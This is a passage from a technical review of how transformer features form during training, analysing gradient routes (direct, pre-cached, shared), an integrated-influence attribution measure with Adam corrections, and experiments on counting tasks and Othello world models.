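The same gradient can be split in other ways. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, express the early weights of a transformer as combinations of statistics of its training text. Their theory covers a model with attention but no feed-forward blocks, which starts with weights at or near zero. At first such a model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. Wherever "red" precedes "ball", the gradient favours a higher score for "ball" after "red" and slightly lower scores for all other tokens. Starting from zero, the first step sets the output matrix to the learning rate times

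B(u,v) = P(u) · P(v | u) − P(u)/V,

which measures how often token v directly follows token u, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary. The value matrices begin to change at the second step. They combine B with a context statistic, which records how often one token occurs anywhere before another and links "fish" to "pond" and "lake" in children's stories. The attention weights begin to change at the third step. They also draw on a measure of which tokens are interchangeable, in that similar tokens precede them.

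This analysis sorts the gradient by content, and its categories don't correspond to the three routes. The output matrix lies above every layer, so all of B counts as shared for every r(i,k), although the training signal for B at each position comes from that position's own next token. In a one-layer version of the model, pre-caching is impossible because attention reads only fixed token vectors, but the value matrix still learns the context statistic from each position's own loss. So a feature can represent distant words even if it didn't come from the loss at a distant position. What a feature represents and which route produced it have to be determined separately.

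The theorem covers only the first five training steps of the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on sequences of 200 words with a learning rate of 0.005. In practice, the predicted and learned weights agreed for far longer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, stayed above 0.998 throughout 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward blocks, relations between tokens matched the corpus statistics closely early in training and then diverged from them, starting in the lower layers.

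## Measuring how much each route contributed to a feature

The three components are lists of weight changes, while a feature is a direction in the residual stream. To connect them, Rofin and colleagues measure how far a feature is from its final form at each training step and how much each component reduces that distance.

### Feature mismatch and influence

Let θ be the weights at some moment in training and θ* the weights at the end. For a text, a place (i,k) and a feature direction w, the feature mismatch is

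R(θ) = ½ · (⟨w, r_θ(i,k)⟩ − ⟨w, r_θ*(i,k)⟩)²,

which is half the squared difference between the feature's value in the unfinished model and its value in the finished one. The influence of a gradient component G is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along G:

I(G) = d/dε R(θ + εG) at ε = 0, which equals ⟨∇R(θ), G⟩.

The second form follows from the chain rule and is the one to compute. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure, moves the weights against the gradient computed on a batch of texts. So if moving the weights along G would raise the mismatch, the training step lowers it, and a positive influence means progress towards the finished feature.

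The inner product also leaves out the weights above layer k, because ∇R is zero for them.

Influences can be added up over training for a simple reason. One SGD step with step size η takes the weights from θ_t to θ_t − η∇L. To first order, the mismatch then falls by

R(θ_t) − R(θ_{t+1}) ≈ η · ⟨∇R(θ_t), ∇L⟩ = η · [I(direct) + I(pre-cached) + I(shared)],

because the three components sum to ∇L. When we add these equations for all steps, every intermediate mismatch appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only R(θ_0) − R(θ*) remains. The mismatch of the finished model with itself is zero, so

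R(θ_0) ≈ η · Σ_t [I_t(direct) + I_t(pre-cached) + I_t(shared)].

A component's integrated influence is the sum of its influences over all steps. Multiplying this sum by η gives the component's share of the initial mismatch.

This derivation follows the mismatch on one fixed text, but Rofin and colleagues measure it on the current training batch, so the intermediate terms cancel only approximately. The measurement may also be biased, because a training step tends to change the model most on the texts in its own batch. Measuring the mismatch on a fixed set of other texts would remove both problems but would require an extra forward pass.

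Data attribution, which estimates how much individual training examples affected a model, already uses sums of this form. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes a method called TracIn that takes any function of the weights and computes the inner product of its gradient and a given example's gradient at each step that used the example. It multiplies each inner product by the step size and adds up the results. Rofin and colleagues' measure has the same structure, with the mismatch as the function and a gradient component in place of the example's gradient.

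### The two-position example again

In the example with a single weight a = 0.5, the stream at position 1 is r1 = a, and the components for r1 are 0, −1.5 and −3. Training ends at a = 0.95, where the gradients from the two positions cancel. If we take r1 as the feature, its initial mismatch is ½ · (0.5 − 0.95)² = 0.10125, and the gradient of the mismatch is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. Multiplying this gradient by each component gives the influences at the first step. The last row of the table gives the integrated influences times the step size, for a run with very small steps.

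| | direct | pre-cached | shared | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient at the first step | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| influence at the first step | 0 | 0.675 | 1.35 | 2.025 |
| share of the initial mismatch over the whole run | −0.010 | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.101 |

At a step size of 0.01, the formula predicts that the first step will lower the mismatch by 0.01 · 2.025 = 0.02025. The step actually takes a to 0.545 and lowers the mismatch by 0.01924. At a step size of 0.1, a single step takes a to 0.95 and removes the whole mismatch of 0.10125, but the formula predicts a fall twice as large. Over a complete run, the predicted falls add up to 5 per cent more than the actual fall at a step size of 0.01 and 0.5 per cent more at 0.001.

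The direct influence is zero at the first step because position 1 starts with a perfect prediction. It is negative afterwards because the loss at position 1 pulls the weight back once a rises above 0.5. At the end of training the components are 0.45, −0.15 and −0.30, and the feature stays in place because two routes cancel the third. But all three influences are zero, because no mismatch is left to reduce. Integrated influence therefore measures what moved a feature to its final value, but not what keeps it there.

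### Two training runs

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Train the model as usual and keep the finished weights θ*.
2. Fit a linear probe to the finished model for each feature, at each position and layer of interest, to get the directions w.
3. Train a second time from the same initial weights, with the same random seed and the same order of data, so that the run repeats the first one.
4. At each batch, compute the three components.
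5. Run the batch through the finished model as well, compute the mismatch for each probe, and backpropagate it to get ∇R.
6. Take the inner product of ∇R with each component and add the results to three running totals.

The second run is necessary because neither w nor θ* exists until the first run ends. One could instead save every component during the first run and take the inner products later, but Rofin and colleagues rule this out because it would take far too much disk space. Their Othello model has about 4.7 million weights and trains for 5,000 steps. Saving three components per step in 32-bit numbers would take roughly 280 gigabytes for a single position and layer.

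Replaying the run saves disk space but still takes a lot of computation, because each probe needs its own backpropagation of the mismatch in addition to the detached passes. Even with this small model, Rofin and colleagues measured influence for only 16 of the 64 squares, at every fourth turn, in one training run. For Gemma 2, a large pretrained model, they estimated influence from the finished model instead of retraining.

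The replay also has to match the first run. If it drifts, it ends at different weights and some mismatch remains, so a simple check is whether the mismatch is zero at the last step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in attribution methods that follow the training run. They counted floating-point rounding and non-deterministic GPU arithmetic among the errors that no attribution formula can remove, and found them small compared with the total error.

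### Correcting for Adam

Rofin and colleagues train with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser than SGD. For each weight, Adam keeps a first moment m, which is a running average of recent gradients, and a second moment v, which is a running average of their squares. It moves the weight by

−η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where the hats mark a correction for averages that start at zero and ε is a tiny constant. Weights with consistently large gradients get their steps scaled down, and weights with small gradients get theirs scaled up. Because of the squares, we cannot run Adam on each component separately and expect the three steps to add up to the real one.

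The correction is to keep a separate first moment for each component,

m_t(direct) = β₁ · m_{t−1}(direct) + (1 − β₁) · direct component at step t,

and likewise for the other two, while using one common second moment computed from the whole gradient. The step for each component is then

step(direct) = −α · m_t(direct) / (1 − β₁^t), with α = η / (√v̂ + ε).

The three first moments always sum to Adam's own first moment, and all three steps use the same α, so the steps sum exactly to Adam's step. The remaining approximation is the first-order estimate of how that step changes the mismatch.

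The sign needs attention here, because an Adam step already contains the minus sign that a gradient lacks. Inserting the step into the definition of influence, as Rofin and colleagues describe, would give a negative number for progress. To keep positive influence as movement towards the finished feature, we have to reverse the sign:

influence under Adam = −⟨∇R, step⟩.

The published values evidently follow this convention, since the totals are positive where features form. The step also includes η, so the sum over training approximates the initial mismatch without another factor.

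The three steps add up exactly, but each depends on the other components through v, so under Adam a component's share of a step is not the step it would have produced by itself. In the two-position example, Adam's first step raises a by almost exactly η, whatever the size of the gradient, because m̂ and √v̂ have the same magnitude. The correction assigns a third of this step to the pre-cached component and two thirds to the shared one. But without the shared gradient, the pre-cached gradient would also have raised a by η. Under SGD, removing the shared gradient would have left exactly the pre-cached third of the SGD step.

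Gradient clipping and weight decay, two other common training settings, require additions. Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set limit, so all three components have to be scaled by the same factor before they enter the moments. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step. This pull doesn't come from a loss or belong to any route, so it needs a fourth term. AdamW, the version of Adam most used for language models, adds the decay directly to the step, which makes the fourth term easy to compute.

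Leaving out weight decay's contribution can matter a good deal. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained a two-layer transformer to track the nesting depth of brackets, then continued training with different amounts of weight decay. A linear probe explained 99 per cent of the variance in depth without weight decay, 85 per cent with the original amount, and 71 per cent with twice that amount. A small nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent in all three cases, so the network still held the information, but weight decay had changed how directly a linear probe could read it. The original weight decay of 1.0 is much stronger than language models normally use, and Rofin and colleagues list none among their settings. Anyone applying the method to an ordinary AdamW run would still need to measure weight decay's contribution before leaving it out.

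### Gradient or update

In another 2026 paper, *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu argues that studies of how features form should use the gradient before Adam processes it, not the optimiser's steps. Momentum mixes old gradients into those steps, Adam's scaling changes the relative size of the entries, and weight decay adds a drift unrelated to any feature.

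Xu studied small transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 97. These models grok, meaning they memorise the training examples long before they can answer new ones correctly. At each checkpoint, Xu found the three main directions in a window of recent AdamW steps and, separately, in a window of recent gradients. Xu then nudged the attention weights along each direction and measured the change in how sensitive the correct answer's score was to the embedded input, as a stand-in for the model's features. The peak effect was 3 to 9 times that of random nudges for the AdamW directions, depending on the operation, and 121 to 220 times for the gradient directions, averaged over three runs.

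In a model that learned four operations at once, the directions from AdamW steps did no better than random ones. Directions from each operation's own gradient had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones.

Much of the gap in the single-operation models follows from the design. Xu points out that the gradient and the feature measure are built from the same derivatives of the network, so a small move along the gradient is bound to change the measure a lot. With a window of one gradient, which involves no trend analysis, the ratio was 648. The comparison with four operations also changes two things at once, replacing steps with gradients and the combined objective with separate ones. This comparison may mainly show that contributions need to be separated before they cancel, which Rofin and colleagues' split already does.

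Xu also tested whether the directions cause learning. Removing them from the gradient barely changed the time to grokking, from 3,358 steps to 3,300. Keeping only those three directions cut it to 1,525 steps, but keeping only three random directions cut it to 1,425. Xu concludes that the directions indicate where features form but are not a unique cause.

The optimizer's step seems a better measure than the raw gradient of how much each route contributed to a feature, because only the step changes the weights. If Adam scales a large gradient entry down to almost nothing, that entry contributes almost nothing to the feature. The scaling also affects the finished network. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples reports that transformers trained with Adam develop a few dimensions with unusually large values in the residual stream, while those trained with SGD do not. Attributing features by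 raw gradients would miss such effects.

According to *dattri-LLM* (2026), a growing number of data attribution methods score the update that an example induces instead of its gradient. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites work in which choosing training data by Adam-aware scores consistently beat choosing it by SGD-based scores. Deng and colleagues tested both kinds of score by leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a formula that assumed SGD had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the true effects, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for a formula that accounted for AdamW.

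This supports taking the optimiser into account, though it doesn't validate Rofin and colleagues' particular correction. Deng and colleagues trace how a change in the gradient alters both of Adam's moments and all the steps that follow, whereas Rofin and colleagues treat the second moment as fixed and look only one step ahead.

The choice between the gradient and the optimizer step may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. In the late phase of one grokking experiment, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found gradients so small that the constant ε set the scaling for almost every weight. AdamW then acted as plain gradient descent with momentum, in which the gradient and the step can point in nearly the same direction. Computing the influences from both during a single replay would show whether the choice changes which route contributed more. Rofin and colleagues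 report only the Adam version.

### Where the measure can mislead

Integrated influence does not estimate what would have happened without a route. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) makes the general point that attribution along a training run measures how well gradients align at each state the model passes through, but omits how a change carries forward through later steps. In the two-position example, training without the pre-cached component would end at a = 0.929 instead of 0.95. The feature would still travel 95 per cent of the distance from its starting value, because the shared component would make up for most of the missing contribution. Yet the pre-cached component accounts for 0.037 of the initial mismatch of 0.101. An experiment that cuts a route can therefore disagree with an attribution that measures it, even when both are correct.

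The measure also counts only progress towards the final direction. Suppose the direct component writes a property along one axis of the stream early in training, and the shared component later moves it to a perpendicular axis. A probe fitted at the end finds only the later axis, so the direct component gets no credit for first putting the information there. The shared component gets credit even though it only changed the encoding. Xu's bracket model shows that encodings can change after a network has learned a property. Fitting probes at several checkpoints would show whether the direction had moved.

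Some of the mismatch is also unrelated to the property that the probe is meant to read. Suppose that the projection onto w starts at 0 for every text and ends with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average mismatch at the start is ½ · (25 + 1) = 13, of which 12.5 comes from a constant offset that doesn't distinguish one text from another. A route that produced only the offset would appear to have built nearly the whole feature. Subtracting each model's average projection before comparing the models would prevent this. Even then, if the probe's correlation with the property is 0.8, 36 per cent of the variance in the projection is unrelated to the property, and matching that part still counts as progress.

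Another difficulty is that the total influence is positive for almost any direction, even a random one. It approximates the initial mismatch, which is above zero whenever the value along w changes during training. A positive total is therefore no evidence that the network learned the property or uses it. A useful control would be to repeat the measurement for random directions and for probes trained on random labels, like those of Hewitt and Liang. If the three routes contribute to the real feature in the same proportions as to these controls, the split probably reflects how the stream as a whole developed.

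A component's integrated influence can be close to zero because it never affected the feature, or because it strengthened the feature early in training and weakened it later. Plotting the running total over training distinguishes these cases. Influence sizes are also hard to compare between features, because doubling the length of w quadruples every influence. Dividing each component's integrated influence by the total for that feature removes the dependence on length, but the result becomes unstable when components of opposite sign nearly cancel.

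## Two counting tasks whose solution is known

Rofin and colleagues first tried their methods on two small tasks, Majority and Conditioned Majority, for which we can work out in advance what a transformer needs to compute. They cut routes during training to see whether the relevant features became harder to recover. They also measured integrated influence in models trained without these cuts, to see whether it indicated the same routes.

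### The tasks and their circuits

Both tasks use a vocabulary of three tokens, here called A, B and C. Each sequence has ten random tokens followed by ten output tokens. In Majority, the output is the most frequent of the first ten tokens. In Conditioned Majority, it is the token that most often came directly after an A. If several tokens tie, each output is a random choice among them.

In the input A B A C A B B C A B, A and B each occur four times and C twice, so the outputs in Majority are a random mix of A and B. The tokens after the four As are B, C, B and B, so every output in Conditioned Majority is B.

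A single attention head can solve Majority. At position 10, it gives each of the ten positions a weight of 0.1, which adds a blend of 40 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent C to the residual stream. The rest of the network only has to favour the tokens with the largest shares. Rofin and colleagues track the feature "the most frequent token so far".

The natural solution to Conditioned Majority uses two attention layers. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and is marked if that token was A. In the example, the marked positions are 2, 4, 6 and 10. In the second layer, position 10 spreads its attention evenly over the marked positions and reads their tokens, which gives three parts B to one part C. The tracked feature is the mark, "the preceding token is A".

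This circuit closely resembles an induction head. As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines it, an induction head predicts B if the current token is A and B came after the previous A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single attention layer can do this only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

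For ten tokens, however, the theorem rules out very little, because four heads of width 128 have a size far above ten. One attention layer could bring all ten tokens and their positions to position 10, where the feed-forward block could work out the answer. So the two-layer circuit is the efficient solution to Conditioned Majority, but not the only possible one.

The first ten tokens are random, so the best prediction for each gives every possible token a probability of one third, whatever came before. Both tracked features are therefore NTP-useless at positions 1 to 9. They become useful at position 10, where the next token is the first output. In Conditioned Majority, though, the mark at position 10 determines only whether the tenth token counts as coming after an A. The marks at positions 2 to 9 determine this for the tokens at those positions, and they help only with predictions beyond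 the next token.

### Untied training and the two roles

Myopic training cuts the pre-cached route, as before. To cut circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues introduce untied training, which uses one set of weights for the positions before an index m and another for the positions after it. The later positions still attend to keys and values that the first set computed, but their losses can change the first set only through gradients that flow back through attention. In both tasks m is 10. Position 10 predicts the first output, so it has to use the second set for the cut to be complete.

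Untied training stops weight sharing only between the random input and the outputs, so it does not remove everything that the three-way split counts as shared. The input positions still share weights with one another. If the output losses train the network to store a mark at position 4, the same weights also store one at position 7.

Rofin and colleagues expect pre-caching to make it possible to learn circuits that need several attention layers. If a feature never helps a position predict its own next token, the direct gradient does not favor learning it at any position, so there is no feature for weight sharing to spread or for later layers to use. They expect circuit sharing, in contrast, to carry a feature from positions where it is useful to positions where it is not. Cutting circuit sharing should leave a task solvable, because the losses at later positions can still train the earlier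 ones through attention.

Given these roles, a model should solve Majority under every kind of training, because the task needs only the tokens from earlier positions. Without pre-caching, it should fail at Conditioned Majority, whether or not its weights are tied.

### Accuracy with each route cut

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models with four heads and a width of 128 for 3,000 steps of 256 sequences each, using ten random seeds. They tried ordinary and myopic training, each with tied and untied weights, and measured accuracy on the first output token. Later tokens would be a weaker test because the model can often repeat an output it has already seen.

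| Training | Routes from the output losses to the weights at input positions | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, tied | attention and shared weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ordinary, untied | attention | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| myopic, tied | shared weights | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| myopic, untied | none | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Both predictions held. The 0.96 is the more surprising Majority result, because in that condition the first set of weights learns only to predict random tokens. The second set can still recover the counts by averaging its inputs, because almost any weights keep three tokens distinguishable in a 128-dimensional stream.

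We can calculate a baseline for the accuracy of 0.76 from the 59,049 possible inputs. We count every tied token as correct, because accuracies near 1.00 would otherwise be impossible, and accept any answer for the 2.6 per cent of inputs in which no token comes after an A. Always answering B would then be correct 50 per cent of the time. A better rule is to ignore order and pick the most frequent token, after subtracting one from the count of A because the first A has no A before it. This would be correct 74 per cent of the time.

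So the myopic models did barely better than a method that needs only one attention layer and no marks, and they may well have learned something close to plain counting. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports a plain-counting stage in ordinary training on a related task. Its two-layer models had to predict the next token in sequences of two or three symbols, each sequence with its own random probabilities for which symbol follows which. The models first gave all symbols equal probability, then used the symbols' overall frequencies in the sequence, and finally, after a rapid change, counted what had followed the current symbol.

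Edelman and colleagues also found, in a simplified model, that the training signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer's weights are to correct. Conditioned Majority has the same dependence, because marks help little until something reads them. Ordinary training can strengthen the marks and the reading together, but under myopic training, better reading does not strengthen the marks at earlier positions.

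Rofin and colleagues conclude that the two-layer circuit cannot develop without pre-caching. For the untied myopic model, this is nearly true by construction, since no output loss reaches the first set of weights. The conclusion is less certain for the tied model. There, the mark at position 10 helps with the prediction at that position, so direct learning could build it, and the shared weights would then write it at the other positions too. The second layer could read those marks without pre-caching. The signal is weak because it concerns only one of the tokens to be counted, and the model evidently did not learn from it within 3,000 steps.

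Some of the fall to 0.76 may also come from their stricter form of myopic training. Repeating the experiment with Wu and colleagues' cut would show how much.

### What the probes found

For each condition, Rofin and colleagues fitted linear probes to the stream after the first layer. The probes recovered both features least well from the myopic untied models, and restoring either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved the scores. The improvement from sharing is expected in Majority, because predictions at the output positions depend on the most frequent token. Training on those predictions produces a counting head, which also runs at the input positions, where it isn't needed.

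The scores are harder to interpret in absolute terms because Rofin and colleagues give no baseline from an untrained network. A baseline matters especially for Majority. Attention heads with small random weights attend almost equally to all earlier positions, so even an untrained first layer computes a rough running average of the tokens. A probe could probably recover much of "the most frequent token so far" from that average. The differences between conditions are therefore better evidence than any single score.

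### An attribution result that does not fit

Rofin and colleagues then measured integrated influence in the ordinary models. In Majority, as the theory predicted, the shared component contributed most at the input positions, and the pattern reversed at position 10, where the feature first helps predict the next token.

The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. In the untied model, pre-cached influence built the mark at the input positions, as the theory predicts. This test is stricter than it looks, because the gradient that builds the same mark at the other input positions counts as shared. In the tied model, no component clearly dominated, although that model also solved the task almost perfectly. The untied model had better probe scores, despite having one fewer route.

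Rofin and colleagues suggest that shared gradients from the output positions led the tied model to learn a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut. This is plausible because output positions can often predict the next token by repeating an earlier output, and the tied model has to use the same weights both to do this and to mark the tokens after each A. In the untied model, the first set of weights doesn't have to do the repeating.

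The small number of possible inputs makes a shortcut easier to learn and harder to detect. If the 102,400 training sequences were independent random draws, they would cover about 82 per cent of all possible inputs, and the model would train on each sequence more than seven times. High accuracy on new draws would then be weak evidence that the model had learned a general rule. Still, pure memorisation at position 10 is an unlikely explanation, because it requires nothing from earlier positions, so the myopic models could have done it too.

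An unclear attribution doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut, either. If training runs with different seeds reached different solutions, averaging their influences could also blur the pattern. Attention maps would be a more direct test. Edelman and colleagues used them to show that their model's first layer attended to the preceding token and its second layer to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Testing on inputs withheld from training would also help, because the general circuit should still work on them.

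### Features learned before the loss falls

The mark in Conditioned Majority may bring no benefit early in training, when nothing in the network uses it yet. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found that some features form in ordinary training while the loss is still almost flat. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. On several tasks, the loss hardly moved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, linear probes could recover intermediate results, such as the carry bits in addition. Unlike Rofin and colleagues, they compared the probes with a baseline from a network with random weights. They call these early features "quiet" and those learned during or after the drop "loud".

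To test whether the models used the quiet features, Naidu and colleagues moved the stream to the nearest point where the probe gave both answers equal probability. Removing carry bits this way in 16-bit addition raised the loss from below one billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing another quiet feature, a bit of the first operand, made no difference in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition.

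The network learns both quiet features and NTP-useless features without an obvious immediate reward, but "quiet" describes when a feature forms relative to the fall in loss, while "NTP-useless" describes whether the best possible prediction at a position needs it. The carry bits are quiet, yet the model needs them to predict the output bits. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the carry bits lower the loss so little at first because these tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some carries right does not prevent errors until the other parts of the computation work. An NTP-useless feature can lower the total loss as soon as a later position uses it.

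In one task, the model reads a list of integers and outputs the contiguous stretch with the largest sum. A quiet feature at each input position records whether the previous number was negative. Naidu and colleagues computed the loss only from the equals sign onwards, so predictions at the input positions did not contribute to it, and the direct component of the gradient there was exactly zero. The feature must have come from the loss at later positions, through attention or shared weights. Removing the feature from the trained model raised the loss from 0.0046 to 0.0143, while removing a random direction raised it to 0.0063.

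Many quiet features again became harder to recover after the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues think the models may have switched to other representations. Integrated influence would miss these features unless both the probes and the endpoint of the calculation came from an earlier checkpoint.

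## Othello: board squares that do and do not affect the next move

In the counting tasks, whether a feature is useful depends only on the position, whereas in Othello a square can matter for the next move in one game but not at the same turn of another. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line. The enclosed discs then change colour. The training data list only the squares played, so a model that represents the board has to compute these changes from the moves.

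### Does the model have a board?

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. The model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent. Nonlinear probes predicted the state of a square from the best layer with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

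The model also uses this board to predict moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues added a probe direction to the residual stream to change the colour that the probe decoded for one disc. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, against 2.72 without the intervention.

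Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they pointed out that a model can nearly always predict legal moves and still confuse different boards. They tested whether a model allows the same continuations after openings that lead to the same board, and different continuations after openings that lead to different boards. They applied both tests to two of Li and colleagues' models, one trained on championship games and the other on random games.

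| Test | championship games | random games |
|---|---|---|
| same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| share of the distinguishing continuations recognised | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| games that stay legal when random legal moves replace one in ten of the model's own | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The model trained on championship games failed badly, but the one trained on random games came close to a perfect score. Rofin and colleagues cite these results as evidence of a fragile world model, but they trained their own model on random games.

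The stronger evidence of fragility comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned copies of a pretrained transformer on 100 labelled examples at a time, then looked at how the copies labelled other move sequences. If the model represents sequences by the boards they produce, sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, pairs of different boards scored 0.625 when their legal moves differed and 0.458 when their legal moves were the same. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model tends to group boards by their legal moves.

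Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could account for some of the difference. The model still represented the squares that do not affect the next move. After fine-tuning to report which colour had more discs, a task that depends on every disc, the pretrained transformer was 95.6 per cent accurate, while one trained on that task from random weights reached 75.4 per cent. An analysis of the gradient therefore needs to explain why a model would represent all the squares but some of them less well.

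### The flip test

Rofin and colleagues sort the squares by changing the colour of one disc at a time. If this changes the set of legal moves, the disc's square is NTP-useful on that board. Otherwise, it is NTP-useless. Suppose X is to move and a row reads X, O, O, empty. X can play in the empty square because the new disc would enclose both Os.

| Change | row afterwards | can X play in the empty square? | the changed square is |
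|---|---|---|---|
| none | X O O empty | yes | |
| flip the X | O O O empty | no | useful |
| flip the first O | X X O empty | yes | useless |
| flip the second O | X O X empty | no | useful |

The first O is useless only because of the discs around it. If the third square were empty, the row would read X, O, empty, empty, and the colour of that O would decide whether X could play there. A model therefore cannot learn to always ignore the second square, and has to use other squares to determine whether it matters.

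The test concerns only a disc's colour. If the first O were missing, X could no longer play at the end of the row, so the model needs to represent that a disc is there even when its colour makes no difference. Rofin and colleagues code the discs of the player to move as 1, the opponent's as −1 and empty squares as 0, and flipping a square changes its sign. An empty square stays at 0, so every empty square would count as useless under the test, although players can move only to empty squares. Rofin and colleagues therefore leave empty squares out when they compare the influences.

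Changing one disc at a time also misses cases where two lines make the same move legal. Flipping a disc in one line leaves the move legal through the other, so the test can label discs in both lines useless. Flipping one disc in each line would make the move illegal, so some of the squares labelled useless are still needed to predict the next move. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

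### Influence on useful and useless squares

Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, four heads and a width of 256 on 5.12 million random games, using each game once. They then repeated the run to compute integrated influence, the total contribution of each gradient component to moving a feature towards its final value. For each square they used one probe direction but calculated the feature mismatch separately for games where the square was useful and games where it was useless. They measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth position from 4 to 56.

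The table gives their 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Component | useful squares | useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

In both columns, the midpoints of the three component intervals add up to the midpoint of the combined interval, so they can serve as rough estimates. For useless squares, the total is 7.2. The shared component contributes about 6.4 and the pre-cached component adds 1.8, while the direct component subtracts about 1.0, although its interval includes zero. For useful squares, the total is 15.6. The shared component contributes 8.6 and the direct component 7.6, while pre-caching makes no clear difference.

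The totals for useful and useless squares differ by about 8.4, and the direct contributions alone differ by 8.6. This fits Rofin and colleagues' explanation of the fragile world model, in which training on the next move strengthens the representation of squares that affect it, while the other two components still supply some signal for the rest. The probe scores fit it too. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but they still recovered useless squares better than chance. The positive influence total for useless squares could not have shown that the model represents them, because almost any direction has a positive total.

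The near-zero direct influence on useless squares is informative because the design does not guarantee it. Adam computes each step from a whole batch, so the direct component also includes gradient from games in which the same square was useful at the same position. The weights and probe direction are the same for all games, so learning from those games could also have improved the feature in games where the square was useless. There is no clear sign that it did, but the interval reaches up to 2.74, so a modest effect is possible.

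The gap in probe scores could also arise because useless discs flip more often. A move is legal only if the empty square is next to an opponent's disc, so useful discs often lie at the edge of the filled area. Useless discs may more often lie inside it, where they can change colour many times. If the model tracks such discs less accurately, probes would recover them less well even without any difference in the training signal. Comparing useful and useless discs that had flipped equally often would separate the two explanations.

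All the influence measurements come from one training run, so the confidence intervals can reflect variation within that network, such as between squares and positions, but not variation between random seeds. The squares also share weights, so they are not independent samples. The direct intervals for useful and useless squares are only 0.11 apart, and a few more runs could easily make them overlap.

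The 16 central squares are also atypical of the board. Four of them hold discs from the start, and all can change colour repeatedly, whereas a disc in a corner can never flip. The balance of components might be quite different near the edges.

Results also varied a good deal from position to position, and Rofin and colleagues call them noisy. They say the direct component seems to become less important relative to the pre-cached one later in the game, but that more experiments are needed. A finding by Nanda and colleagues might help explain such a trend. From about the thirtieth move, their model more and more often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. With few empty squares left, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves, and the loss would then depend less on the colours of individual discs.

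### Why pre-caching may matter more than its influence suggests

Pre-caching contributes little in the influence table, but training a myopic Othello model without it suggested that it matters more. The myopic model performed worse than the ordinary model, and probes recovered its board much less accurately.

The training procedure may explain some of this. Rofin and colleagues report that myopic training was much less stable on Othello, and their strict version also removes part of the signal that trains attention heads to attend to earlier positions. A model that learns the game poorly would represent the board poorly for many reasons.

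But the two results can also both be right, because the shared component includes pre-caching at other positions. Its estimated value of 6.4 could come mostly from direct learning at positions where the square was useful, or it could include a lot of pre-caching. So Rofin and colleagues' claim that pre-caching and circuit sharing together maintain the useless squares is safer than a claim about which matters more.

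The probes may also miss some pre-caching, because they track the colours on the current board and later positions may rely more on other information. Nanda and colleagues found that their model also encodes which discs each move flips. A linear probe for these flips reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms) of 97 per cent at its best layer.

A record of flips would be useful to later positions because a transformer cannot update the board one move at a time. It has only six or eight layers for up to 60 moves, so each position has to compute its board from information about many earlier moves at once. Some heads in Nanda and colleagues' model attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's, as one would expect if they were collecting that information. Gradient from position 40's own loss that runs back through its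 board to the flips stored at position 20 counts as direct for the board at position 40. Measuring influence on the flip directions at position 20 would be a better test of pre-caching's contribution to the whole board.

### Could attention simply copy the information forward?

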